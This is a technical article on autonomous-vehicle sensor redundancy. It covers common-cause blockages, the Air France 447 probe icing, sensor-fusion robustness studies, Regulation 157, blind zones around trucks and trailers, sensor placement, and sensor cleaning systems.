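Suppose each of two sensors is blocked 1% of the time. If the blockages are independent, both are blocked 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or one hour in 10,000 hours of driving.

Freezing spray doesn't choose one sensor at a time, however. When one event disables several sensors at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A simple model uses β for the share of each sensor's blocked time that comes from events that block both, and p for the total share of time that each sensor is blocked. The chance that both are blocked is then approximately

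P(both) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If a tenth of the blocked time is shared, β is 0.1 and both sensors are blocked for 0.001 + 0.000081 of the time, or about 0.11%. The vehicle spends about 11 hours in 10,000 without either sensor, about eleven times as long as before, although neither sensor has become less reliable. Shared events account for nearly all of that time.

Adding a third sensor of the same kind hardly helps if the same events block it too. The chance that all three are blocked is 0.001 + 0.009³, still about 0.10%. With only two sensors, halving the shared fraction of blockages to a twentieth would lower the chance that both are blocked to 0.06%. Once a vehicle has two sensors facing the same way, its designers may therefore gain more from separating them or keeping them clean than from adding a third.

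Sensors can fail together even when no single event blocks both. Suppose a tenth of all driving takes place in winter storms, and each sensor is blocked for a tenth of that time and never otherwise. Each is then blocked for 1% of all driving. Even if the blockages within a storm are independent, both sensors are blocked at once for 1% of storm time, or 0.1% of all driving. That is ten times the 0.01% found by multiplying their overall rates.

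The one-tenth share in these examples is an assumption. The true share depends on the vehicle and climate, and it would be much higher for two cameras under the same sheet of snow than for a front camera and a roof lidar. Measuring it requires records of when each sensor was blocked, because separate failure rates can't be used to work out how often the sensors fail together.

### The airspeed probes of Air France 447

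Aviation has a well-documented case of redundant sensors failing together. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's airspeed was calculated partly from the readings of three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of oncoming air. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, each probe supplied a separate speed-measuring system and had its own heating-control computer.

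The flight control computers normally used the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the other two, the computers rejected it and averaged the rest. This protects against one bad probe. But all three probes were flying through the same cloud, and ice crystals probably obstructed them at nearly the same time. The BEA found no malfunction in the heating computers. Crystals can build up inside a working probe if they arrive faster than the heater and drain holes can remove them.

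The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the standby speed fell moments later. The autopilot disconnected. The obstruction started the chain of events that led to the crash, but it wasn't the only cause. Although the left-hand speed was wrong for only 29 seconds, the pilots' control inputs led to a stall from which they didn't recover. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

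The aircraft also had inertial units, a different modality that gave its speed over the ground without using the probes. But a wing's lift depends on airspeed, which can differ widely from ground speed because of wind.

### Blocking one sensor in a test

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a working sensor compensates for a blocked one. It tests BEVFusion, widely used research software that converts camera and lidar data into a shared overhead map and detects objects there. The researchers used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. They did not retrain the software, which had learned from clean data.

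To imitate dirt on the cameras, they blurred parts of the images in the shapes of real dirt patterns. For the lidar, they deleted 90% of the points at random. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), in per cent.

| Sensors used | Clean data | Cameras blurred | 90% of lidar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

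Combining the sensors helped in both cases. With the lidar thinned to a tenth of its points, the combined system scored 50.1, compared with 35.6 for clean cameras alone and 34.1 for the thinned lidar alone, so even a badly degraded lidar added useful information to the cameras' data.

In one example, the combined system detected an object at once, but the thinned lidar detected it only five samples later, when it was closer. At two samples a second, the delay was about 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres.

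Kumar and colleagues conclude that BEVFusion relies more on lidar than on cameras. The clean scores support this, but comparing the two combined scores is less convincing because the lidar damage was so severe. Removing only 30% of the lidar points lowered the combined score by 1.3, less than the 2.8 lost by blurring the cameras. The combined score stayed above 62 even with 70% of the lidar points gone, and most of the loss came from removing more than that.

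Kumar, Truong and colleagues (2025) also tested radar in an earlier study, *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion*. They had software mark the areas occupied by vehicles on an overhead map and scored it by intersection over union, which is 100 when the marked area matches the true one exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap.

| Sensors used | Clean cameras | Cameras with blurred dirt patterns | Points lost |
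|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 47.4 | 34.3 | 13.1 |
| Cameras and radar | 55.7 | 43.1 | 12.6 |
| Cameras and lidar | 60.8 | 50.3 | 10.5 |
| Cameras, radar and lidar | 64.5 | 54.5 | 10.0 |

In the study, dirty cameras lowered the score by 27.6% when the system used cameras alone and by 15.5% when it used all three modalities. Much of the difference between those percentages comes from dividing by a higher starting score, since the loss in points shrank only from 13.1 to 10.0. The extra sensors did more to improve overall performance than to replace what the dirty cameras had lost, though the full system with dirty cameras still outscored clean cameras alone.

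### Training with a sensor removed

A vehicle can fail to use a working backup sensor because its software was trained on both sensors together. In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) removed all lidar data from a BEVFusion network trained on both cameras and lidar. The network's mAP dropped from 66.9% to 1.1%, even though the cameras were clean and working. The camera-only score of 35.6% in the previous experiment probably came from a version of BEVFusion trained for cameras alone.

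The remedy is to withhold one sensor's data from some training examples. In ordinary training, the network receives camera and lidar data from a scene, predicts the objects in it, and adjusts its weights to bring its predictions closer to the correct answers. When the lidar data is missing, the correct answers stay the same, so the network can reduce its errors only by making better use of the cameras. Over many examples, it learns to work with either sensor or both.

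Essl and colleagues used each scene in three forms: with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. They shuffled all of these together. When both sensors are present, their software averages the two overhead maps, and when one is missing, it passes on the other map unchanged. They compared the result with ordinary BEVFusion and with UniBEV, an earlier system designed to work with different combinations of sensors (mAP in per cent):

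| Sensors available | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| Lidar only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

The training did not lower the score when both sensors worked, and it nearly closed the gap when the cameras were missing. Without lidar, the score was much better than before but still low.

Training for missing sensors helped much less with damaged data. Essl and colleagues also tested five problems, including fog, motion blur and a lidar with fewer beams, using a broader score that combines mAP with errors in position, size and speed. On average, SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its score on clean data, compared with 74.9% for BEVFusion. Software can easily leave out a dead sensor, but a muddy camera keeps delivering images on time, so the software has to detect the mud before it can ignore those images.

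A more elaborate detector from the chip company Qualcomm keeps much more of its accuracy without lidar. In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) randomly dropped sensors during training with a probability of 0.15. The detector reached 74.9% mAP with both sensors. Without cameras it kept 85.2% of that score, or about 64% mAP, and without lidar it kept 67.3%, or about 50% mAP.

The scores don't establish Narayanan and colleagues' claim that the system preserves "essential safety margins" after such a failure. Mean average precision gives a missed parked car far from the vehicle's path the same weight as a missed car straight ahead, and it doesn't measure whether the vehicle could stop in time. The nuScenes tests also reach only 50 metres from the vehicle, while Regulation 157 requires 90 metres at 100 km/h.

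### Why a simulated blockage is easier than mud

In the BEVFusion study, the software blurred parts of the camera images by spreading the light from each masked area over neighbouring pixels, so some information about the scene remained. Opaque mud would have replaced the scene with light from the mud itself. The remaining information may be why the combined system scored slightly higher with blurred cameras (65.7%) than with clean lidar alone (64.7%).

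Random point removal differs even more from a real blockage. Suppose a lidar normally records 50 points on a pedestrian. Removing 90% of all points at random leaves five of them on average, and the chance of losing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A patch of mud in that direction removes all 50 every time, even if it leaves most of the point cloud intact.

On a standard set of simulated faults, thinning the lidar's points lowered MambaFusion's score only from 74.9% to 74.6%, but removing part of the lidar's field of view lowered it to 46.0%. Ordinary BEVFusion fell from 68.5% to 67.8% in the thinning test and to 27.2% in the field-of-view test. A patch of mud is more like the missing field of view, though the benchmark removes much more of the view than a small patch would.

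Simulated weather can also be misleading. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) reports that in simulated snow, a camera-only detector's score fell from 34.7% to 5.1%, while a lidar-only detector's fell only from 59.3% to 55.9%. But the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues gave snow the worst possible rating for its effect on lidar. Simulated snowflakes in the air don't freeze onto the lidar's window, as real snow can.

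The two Kumar studies also blocked one sensor and left the others clean. Their results therefore show how well a second sensor fills in when it works, which is only part of the common-cause calculation. On a slushy road, the lidar meant to replace a dirty camera may be dirty too.

### How a degraded sensor misleads the others

A sensor that gives bad data can do more harm than one that gives none. A standard way to combine estimates can limit this harm by weighting each one by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose a lidar measures a stationary car at 40 metres, with a typical error of 0.2 metres, and software estimates from a camera image that the car is 50 metres away, with a typical error of 2 metres. The lidar gets a weight of 25 and the camera 0.25, so the combined distance is 40.1 metres, only 0.1 metres from the lidar's measurement.

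Now suppose that dirt on the lens caused the camera's error, and that the software still assumes a typical error of 0.2 metres, as it would for a much better sensor. It then weights the camera and lidar equally and calculates a distance of 45 metres. The lidar alone would have been right, and the vehicle may start braking too late. MambaFusion weights its internal data similarly, using uncertainties it has learned to estimate. The method works only if the estimated uncertainty rises when the data gets worse.

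Missing data can also cause errors in a network that treats a lack of echoes as evidence of empty space. MambaFusion scored about 50% without any lidar but only 46% with part of the lidar's view still working. Narayanan and colleagues don't explain the lower score, and the two tests may differ in other ways. One possible reason is that the training removed whole sensors rather than parts of their view. Another is that the software rates possible objects partly by how many lidar points support them, and an object behind a blockage has none, even if the cameras record it clearly.

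SARFusion is designed to keep bad data away from good data. It can decode a possible object in three separate ways, using the cameras, the lidar or both. A small network selects one of these for each object, based on the general conditions and the data around it. For example, it might select the cameras for a distant pedestrian with few lidar points and the lidar for a nearby car. During training, Zhao and colleagues degraded or removed one sensor and taught the network to select the other.

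In simulated fog, SARFusion scored 69.2% mAP, compared with 54.1% for BEVFusion. The gain in snow was much smaller, from 62.8% to 64.8%. The network that chooses between SARFusion's three decoders is essential. An otherwise similar version without it scored only 52.4% on clean data, compared with 70.7% for a single fused decoder.

Another approach is to correct the damaged data before combining it. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, added small correction networks to an existing detector without changing the detector. They trained these networks on simulated damage to improve the detector's results. In simulated snow, correcting the camera data raised one detector's score for finding cars from 34.6% to 54.7%, still far below its 85.9% in clear conditions. Thai and colleagues limit the method to sensors that still provide some evidence and don't assume it can recover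 evidence that is completely missing.

### What Regulation 157 asks

Regulation 157 addresses this problem in paragraph 7.1.8, which states that a "single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event". Its definitions don't include "perception malfunction", but it gives the failure of a single sensor as an example of a system failure. A malfunction without failure therefore probably means that the equipment works but the system gets the scene wrong, as when a radar reports a car that isn't there. A camera that delivers muddy images on time might also qualify.

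The manufacturer must describe how its design deals with such malfunctions and show the technical service, which carries out the approval tests, that the design is safe. The paragraph doesn't require a second sensor or a different type of sensor. A manufacturer could propose comparing several sensors, checking one sensor's detections over time, or slowing down when the data is doubtful.

The word "single" limits what the regulation's paragraph covers. A muddy camera beside a clean radar is a single malfunction, but freezing spray that degrades both is harder to describe as one. The system must still meet the regulation's general requirement to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and winter spray is foreseeable. The manufacturer can't meet that requirement just by showing that each sensor has a backup.

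### The case for cameras alone

The risk of conflicting data is also an argument for using fewer kinds of sensor, and Elon Musk used it to defend Tesla's removal of radar. If the radar indicates a stopped car and the camera shows an empty lane, the software has to select one reading. If it selects the radar's and the lane is empty, the car brakes unnecessarily and may be hit from behind. Using only cameras prevents this conflict, though two cameras with overlapping views can still produce conflicting data.

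A system that combines cameras and lidar can perform worse than a camera-only system when its lidar is partly blocked. With clean cameras but part of the lidar's view missing, BEVFusion scored 27.2%, while BEVFormer, a camera-only detector in the same comparison, scored 41.7% with clean images. MambaFusion, which also combines both sensors, scored 46.0% with the same lidar loss, so the result depends on how the software combines the data. In clear conditions, the two combined systems scored 68.5% and 74.9%, far above the camera-only detector.

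None of these tests includes Tesla's software, which may be much better than the camera-only detectors researchers use for comparison. But the tests show that a developer who adds a sensor also has to make the software detect when that sensor is wrong.

Another argument for cameras is that a cheaper set of sensors can go into more cars, and a modest safety benefit in millions of cars may prevent more crashes than a larger one in a few thousand. This argument is strongest for driver assistance, where an attentive driver provides some of the missing redundancy. Waymo replies that lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years, as more consumer cars have included it, and radar chips have become cheaper too. Waymo doesn't give prices, so its account shows that the cost gap has narrowed but not how large it still is.

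Camera-only developers can also point out that a company with cameras in millions of cars can collect far more examples of rare events than one with a few thousand robotaxis, and can use them to train better software. More examples could well help a network recognise a faint outline in fog. But when glare completely hides a pedestrian from the camera, no amount of training data will let the software detect them, whereas a lidar might.

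Waymo similarly argues that safe AI "requires equally resilient inputs", and that its mix of sensors leaves "nothing to the imagination of a single lens". The second phrase is an overstatement, since a brick wall blocks all of Waymo's cameras and lidars, and the company's post includes no measurements of how well the vehicles drive with a camera covered. It is also a little unfair to Tesla, whose cars have several cameras with different views. Those cameras can fill in for one another when mud covers one of them, but they offer much less protection when the sun shines into every forward-facing camera, which is when a different type of sensor has its clearest advantage.

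## Where sensors are mounted, and the blind zones that remain

A second sensor is a backup only if it covers the same space as the first, which depends on where engineers mount it. Even a clean sensor can't record what the vehicle's own bonnet, roof or trailer blocks from view, but engineers can calculate these blind zones before building the vehicle.

### The ground in front of the bonnet

Suppose a sensor at height h has a view over an edge of the bodywork, which has height b and is a horizontal distance d away. The line from the sensor over the edge drops by h − b over the distance d. By similar triangles, it reaches the ground at a distance from the sensor of

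h·d/(h − b).

If a sensor is 2 metres up and the bonnet edge is 1 metre high and 1.8 metres ahead of it, the nearest visible road is 3.6 metres ahead of the sensor, so the bonnet hides the first 1.8 metres of road beyond its edge. Tall objects in that zone are still partly visible. A toddler 80 cm tall is completely hidden only within about 36 cm of the bonnet edge, but a person lying on the road, 30 cm high, is completely hidden within about 1.3 metres.

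Raising the sensor to 2.5 metres brings the nearest visible ground in from 3.6 metres to 3 metres. Moving the sensor forward instead, so that the edge is 0.9 metres away, brings the nearest visible ground in to 1.8 metres. The worst position is low in the middle of a wide surface. A lidar 20 cm above a car roof 1.6 metres high, and 80 cm from the roof's side edge, has no view of the ground within 7.2 metres of the sensor on that side. Raising it by another 20 cm cuts this to 4 metres.

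Raising a sensor shrinks the blind zone only while the bodywork is what limits its view. A lidar's lowest beam may point only about 25 degrees below the horizontal. From 2 metres up, that beam reaches the ground 4.3 metres away, which is further than the 3.6-metre limit set by the bonnet. From 4 metres up, on the roof of a truck, it reaches the ground 8.6 metres away. A high sensor therefore has to be tilted or combined with lower ones. *Multi-LiCa* (2025) describes EDGAR, a research car at the Technical University of Munich with four slightly tilted lidars around the edge of its roof, which together give an all-round view with a small blind zone. Most of the influential lidar datasets come from cars with a level lidar on the roof.

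Engineers mount sensors high mainly to get a view over traffic. By the same formula, if the far edge of a car's roof is 1.5 metres high and 10 metres ahead, a sensor at 2 metres has a view of the road from 40 metres onwards, and one at 2.5 metres from 25 metres onwards. A sensor in a bumper has no view over the car.

The size of a blind zone also depends on what counts as covered. *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* (2020) counts an area as blind only if no sensor can observe it at any height, and separately maps the areas that no sensor covers 10 cm above the ground. Of the two sets of car sensors it compares, the one with forward- and rear-facing cameras on the sides had much smaller blind zones than the one with a single wide-angle camera on each mirror.

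A small blind zone beside a car may be harmless until the car turns into it. The planning method in *Optimal Trajectory Planning with Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering* (2025) marks each point around the vehicle as visible or blind, tracks the areas the sensors haven't checked, and rules out paths through them.

### Behind a trailer

A trailer creates a much larger blind zone. Suppose a truck has a sensor on each side of its cab, 1.5 metres from the centre line, and a trailer 2.6 metres wide whose rear is 16 metres behind the sensors. The trailer extends 1.3 metres either side of the centre line, so each sensor sits 20 cm outside it and can see along one side.

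The left-hand sensor's line of sight past the trailer's left rear corner moves inwards by 0.2 metres over 16 metres. At that rate, it takes 16 × 1.5/0.2 = 120 metres to move the 1.5 metres to the centre line, where it meets the line from the right-hand sensor. Behind the trailer, the two lines enclose a triangle that neither sensor can observe, 2.6 metres wide at the trailer doors and 120 − 16 = 104 metres long.

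At z metres behind the trailer, the triangle is 2.6 × (1 − z/104) metres wide. It narrows to the width of a car, 1.8 metres, at 32 metres. A whole car can therefore be hidden behind the trailer if its rear bumper is no more than about 32 metres back. Beyond that, its sides extend outside the triangle.

Small changes in the sensors' spacing have a large effect:

| Distance of each sensor from the centre line | Length of the blind zone behind the trailer | Distance within which a car can hide |
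|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 208 m | 64 m |
| 1.5 m | 104 m | 32 m |
| 1.6 m | 69 m | 21 m |
| 1.7 m | 52 m | 16 m |

These figures are for a trailer exactly in line with the cab. If a crosswind pushes the trailer's rear 25 cm to the left, the blind zone stays 104 metres long, but its tip moves to nearly 2 metres left of the cab's centre line.

A single sensor in the middle of the cab leaves a much larger blind zone. If the front of the trailer is 2 metres behind the sensor and taller than it, the trailer blocks about 66 degrees of the sensor's view. At the trailer's rear, the hidden area is 21 metres wide, which includes the lanes on both sides, and it keeps widening with distance.

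Mounting the central sensor above the trailer does little to help either. If the sensor is half a metre above a trailer 4.1 metres high, the nearest visible ground is 131 metres behind the trailer doors, and a car 1.5 metres tall would be hidden anywhere in the first 83 metres.

### Domes, bars and mirror pods

Truck developers have moved their sensors outwards for this reason. In 2020 Waymo described test trucks with two sensor domes instead of the single dome on its cars, and published lidar recordings comparing the blind zone behind a central sensor with the overlapping views of two sensors. According to Waymo's *Designed to deliver*, from late 2021, a single roof dome doesn't suit a truck because the truck is already about as tall as overpasses allow, and roof sensors could leave blind zones beside the cab.

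Waymo's 2021 design had a horizontal bar across the cab with a long-range lidar at each side, and more sensors around the cab. Waymo compared this to a driver permanently leaning out of the window to see round the trailer. The bar also held the sensors rigidly relative to one another, which matters because a truck's cab has its own suspension and moves separately from the chassis. Waymo said its software could make "informed inferences" about what the trailer might be hiding. If the sensors detected a car pulling in behind the trailer, the software can reasonably infer that it is still there, but it has much less evidence of a car that was already there when the trip began.

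Kodiak AI (2023), another driverless-truck company, announced that its fifth-generation truck would carry its sensors mainly in pods on the side mirrors instead of on the roof, at about a human driver's eye level. The company argued that roads are designed around a driver's line of sight, and that technicians can reach a mirror without special equipment. It also added two wide-angle cameras on the bonnet mirrors to cover blind zones.

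According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2024), Kodiak's sixth-generation truck, shown in January 2024, had all its sensors in the two mirror pods. The pods held four lidars in total, and each pod had four cameras and three radars. Kodiak added one of the radars in each pod, facing sideways, to see oncoming traffic from farther away when a truck waits at a T-junction.

Aurora, which hauls freight with driverless trucks in the southern United States, uses a similar arrangement but keeps its close-range sensors separate. *Autonomous Trucking* (Ezzy, 2026), a presentation to California's transport commission, shows main pods that combine long- and mid-range lidar, cameras and radar, with additional lidars and cameras for the area near the truck. Aurora's next long-range lidar is supposed to reach 1,000 metres, or about 34 seconds of driving at motorway speed. The extra range would give a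 truck more time to brake for something ahead, but it would not shrink the blind triangle behind the trailer.

### Sensors on the trailer

The most direct remedy is to put sensors on the back of the trailer. Xie, Song and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator (*TruckV2X*, 2025). They calculated that a passenger car's bodywork hides less than 30% of the area within 30 metres of the car. For a truck and trailer driving straight, the hidden share is about one and a half times as large, and it exceeds 70% when the trailer is at 90 degrees to the cab. In their simulated traffic, the trailer usually hid up to 10 road users and other objects from the cab's sensors, and between 20 and 30 in turns.

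Xie and colleagues then compared a detector that used only the lidars on the cab with one that also used two lidars at the rear of the trailer. The extra lidars raised mean average precision from 39.3% to 49.2%. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the score rose only from 5.5% to 11.9%, so even with sensors at both ends the system missed or inaccurately located most of them.

Waymo's 2021 design had no sensors on the trailers it hauled for its partners. Adding them is difficult in practice because one tractor may pull many trailers during its working life, often from different owners, and each new pairing needs a fresh calibration (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Hitch*). Calibrating means measuring exactly where the sensors are in relation to one another.

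Even that calibration doesn't last, because the trailer swings, pitches under braking and flexes with its load. Zhu and colleagues say that a correct calibration can be wrong milliseconds later. An error of 1 degree in the trailer's angle would shift the estimated position of a car 50 metres behind it by almost 0.9 metres, which could put the car in the wrong lane. Their software continuously estimates the position of the trailer's rear cameras from the images of all six cameras on the truck. In simulation, the best version had an average position error of about 45 cm. That is accurate enough to show that a car is there, but it leaves little margin for deciding whether the truck can change lanes.

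### What the regulation requires with a trailer attached

Under paragraph 5.1.10 of United Nations Regulation 157, an automated lane-keeping system that works while the vehicle is towing must meet all the regulation's requirements, including detection ranges, for the vehicle and trailer together. The manufacturer must show how the system detects that a trailer is present and makes sure it is compatible, and must declare any limits on the trailer's dimensions. Paragraph 7.1.7 also requires the manufacturer to demonstrate how it ensures that sensing is "always sufficient for the length of trailer attached". The regulation doesn't specify where sensors should go, on a trailer or anywhere else.

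Vehicle length matters because the regulation measures rearward detection range from the vehicle's rearmost point. The range requirement applies only to systems that can change lanes. The 2023 text allows ordinary lane changes only for cars and light vans, but any system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes while stopping the vehicle after the driver fails to take over.

Suppose a truck in that situation is travelling at 80 km/h and has to move into a slower lane on a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h. Even if its sensors detect nobody approaching in that lane, the regulation requires it to assume that a car is coming at 150 km/h from just beyond their range. The truck may not force that car to brake harder than 3.7 m/s², with braking starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, or to come closer than the distance the truck travels in half a second. The truck therefore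 needs a detection range of about 70 metres behind the trailer. Sensors on the cab, 16 metres ahead of the trailer's rear, would need a range of 86 metres.

### Searching for a better layout

Geometry shows what a sensor layout misses, but choosing between layouts requires a way to score them. *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Configuration Impact on Deep Learning-Based Perception* (2025) reports that most studies try to maximize coverage of a chosen area or volume. Coverage is easy to calculate, but it gives a cubic metre above a hedge the same weight as one in the lane ahead.

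Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, instead maximise information about where objects are. They divide the space around the car into small cells and use simulated traffic to find the share of the time, p, that a car occupies each one. The uncertainty about a cell is its entropy,

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

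which is zero for a cell that is always empty and greatest for one that is occupied half the time. Next, they trace the beams of each lidar to find the cells they pass through. They define a layout's information gain as the total uncertainty without any lidar minus the uncertainty that remains with that layout. This takes far less work than fitting lidars to a car, collecting data and training a detector for every candidate.

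To check whether the score predicts real performance, Hu and colleagues did the full comparison in simulation. They replayed the same traffic for each layout of four identical lidars and trained detectors separately on the data from each. The layouts imitated those of several self-driving companies. The table gives average precision in per cent for two of the detectors:

| Layout of the four lidars | Cars, PV-RCNN | Cars, PointRCNN | Vans and cyclists, PointRCNN |
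|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked in the centre of the roof | 52.2 | 38.5 | 31.4 |
| In a line across the roof | 55.5 | 48.3 | 28.0 |
| Pyramid (one in front, three behind) | 57.4 | 44.3 | 27.1 |
| Trapezoid (two in front, two behind) | 57.4 | 47.5 | 30.9 |

With the same number of lidars, changing the layout shifted PointRCNN's score for cars by almost 10 points. The stacked layout was the worst for cars but the best for vans and cyclists, so the best choice depends on what the designer most wants to detect. The information score was only a rough guide, since it ranked the line layout above the pyramid for detecting cars, while PV-RCNN did better with the pyramid.

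In *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2024) refined the score and used it to search for new layouts automatically. Their program generates a batch of candidate positions and angles above the roof, scores them, concentrates the next batch around the best ones, and repeats. They compared the resulting layout with seven existing designs in clear conditions. Depending on the detector, it beat the best of them by 0.3 to 0.7 points of mean average precision and the worst by 3.1 to 3.8 points, so avoiding a poor layout improves detection more than refining a good one.

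Li and colleagues found that it helped to mount the lidars higher on average, at different heights and spread out. Their optimised layout did not always do best in adverse conditions, although they describe it as consistently the best. In simulated snow, one detector scored 15.9% with that layout and 27.0% with all four lidars stacked in the centre.

The two studies' results on tilting also conflict. Hu and colleagues found that tilting the side lidars of the pyramid layout lowered PointRCNN's score for cars from 44.3% to 36.9%. In the later study, tilting the side lidars of the line layout raised all three detectors' scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Tilting gives a lidar a better view of the ground beside the car but leaves fewer beams further out, so the result probably depends on how many of the test objects are nearby.

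Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025), in *CODEI*, start from what the vehicle needs to know in order to drive. They run the planning software in simulation and record every place where it has to check for an object. A vehicle limited to 30 km/h, for example, may never need to detect a pedestrian a kilometre away. They then work out which of those places each possible sensor could cover from each mounting position, allowing for the vehicle's own bodywork. Choosing the cheapest adequate set is known as a set cover problem. If xᵢ is 1 when the designer includes option i and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its cost, the task is to minimise

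Σ cᵢxᵢ, with at least one chosen sensor covering every required place.

A designer can aim to minimize the sensors' price, weight, energy use or computing load. In the case study, cameras did better on price and weight, and lidars did better on energy use and computing load. Requiring two sensors to see each place instead of one would add redundancy, but the designer would also have to exclude pairs that the same splash could cover.

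### Why a moved sensor needs new training

Moving a sensor to a better position can make detection worse if the software was trained on data from the old position. Researchers at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology replayed identical simulated scenes through 14 camera layouts on vehicles ranging from a sports car to a heavy truck (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*). They trained four detectors on one layout at a time and tested them on the others. When only the cameras' field of view changed, three of the four detectors almost stopped working.

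Even after training on six sensor layouts, a detector scored between 38% and 71% lower on three unfamiliar layouts than detectors trained specifically for them. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes severe losses for lidar detectors too. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) notes that most placement research still assumes a fixed layout.

Bader and colleagues conclude that changes in camera position matter most, though their evidence is mixed. Their formula for predicting how difficult a change of layout will be gives position the largest weight. But for two of the three detectors the formula suits, leaving out position barely affected the predictions, while leaving out field of view made them much worse. Whichever matters more, a company that moves a camera to remove a blind zone has to budget for new data and training, so it has a reason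 to keep the layout the same across its vehicles.

### One pod, one stone

Grouping sensors in a pod makes them easier to calibrate and replace. Kodiak calibrates its pods in the factory and says a technician can swap one at the roadside in 10 to 15 minutes. But grouping also exposes the sensors to common-cause failure, because a stone, a low branch or a sheet of slush that hits the pod can disable its cameras, lidars and radars together.

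Kodiak answers that the pod on the other side still has a view of the road ahead. The pods do back each other up well in that direction, but poorly to the rear, because the trailer blocks each pod's view of the opposite side. If the left pod fails, the right one can't detect a car to the left of the trailer, however many sensors it contains. The truck could keep to its lane for a while, but it couldn't safely move left. Separate close-range sensors, like those on Aurora's trucks, could cover part of the gap if they are far enough from the pod to avoid damage from the same impact.

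Spreading sensors out exposes some of them to more dirt, because the positions with the best view of the ground are usually the dirtiest. A lidar in the bumper covers the road directly in front of the vehicle, which the bonnet hides from the roof lidar, but it is closer to the spray from the tyres of the car ahead.

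## Keeping sensors clear: airflow, wipers, washers and heaters

When tyre spray covers a lidar in the bumper, cleaning its window restores the view. The next scan then measures whatever the dirt had hidden.

### From a dirty lens to a clean one

Suppose slush hits the left front camera of a robotaxi. The software has to detect the blockage, for example with a network that recognises dirt in images. It then runs a cleaning method suited to the dirt and checks a new image, because the washer may have smeared the slush or run with an empty tank. If part of the view is still blocked, the vehicle can wash the lens again or try another method. If that fails too, it has to slow down or stop.

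According to Waymo (2022), its cameras, lidar and radar classify the weather partly by the raindrops on their windows. A vehicle that detects rain this way could start cleaning its sensors before the drops spoil the image.

| Method | Works best on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped airflow | Fog droplets and fine dust | Raindrops and grit still hit the window |
| Air jet | Loose water and snow | Does little to dried mud |
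| Washer fluid | Mud, insects and bird droppings | The fluid can run out or freeze |
| Wiper | Snow and whatever a washer leaves behind | Wears out and may scratch the window |
| Heating element | Frost, ice and condensation | Slow on thick ice, and leaves dirt behind |

### Why raindrops don't follow the air

Engineers can keep some dirt off a sensor by shaping the housing so that air flows around the window. Waymo's *Guided by the flow* (2023) describes using computer simulations of rain, road spray and other dirt to plan the cleaning system before a vehicle is on the road. Waymo says passive measures can deflect small particles such as fog and dust, but larger ones have too much inertia to change direction abruptly, so removing them takes wipers or air puffers.

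The difference comes from how mass and drag grow with size. A droplet twice as wide has eight times the mass, but the air's drag on it grows by much less. For a very small droplet, the time it takes to adjust to a change in the airflow is roughly

τ = ρd²/18μ,

where ρ is the droplet's density, d its diameter and μ the viscosity of air. For a fog droplet 0.01 mm wide, τ is about 0.3 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, the car covers less than a centimetre in that time, so the droplet can follow air that curves around a housing 20 cm wide. The formula doesn't apply to a raindrop 1 mm wide, because the drag on larger drops follows a different law, but such a drop needs about 2.5 metres to adjust. It flies almost straight through the curving air and hits the window.

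### An air curtain in the rain

A jet of compressed air can push away drops that the air flowing past a moving car can't. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) describes a system built at Johannes Kepler University Linz for less than 100 euros. A blower on the research car feeds air through tubes to a flat nozzle beside the camera, and the nozzle blows a continuous sheet of air across the lens. The blower can supply several cameras.

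A test of an air curtain used one camera on a rainy December day and a small, fast network to detect a pedestrian. Each condition lasted 100 seconds. On average, the network detected the pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather, 8.3% in rain without the air curtain and 41.6% in rain with it.

That is five times as many detections, but the network still missed the pedestrian in more than half the frames. The test didn't measure how many of the remaining misses came from water on the lens and how many from rain in the air, which no lens cleaner can remove. It also used only one camera, one detector and one day's rain, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. A better design might improve the results, because the blower can move 12 cubic metres of air a minute but most of that can't fit through the half-inch tubing. Sabry and colleagues plan to improve the airflow.

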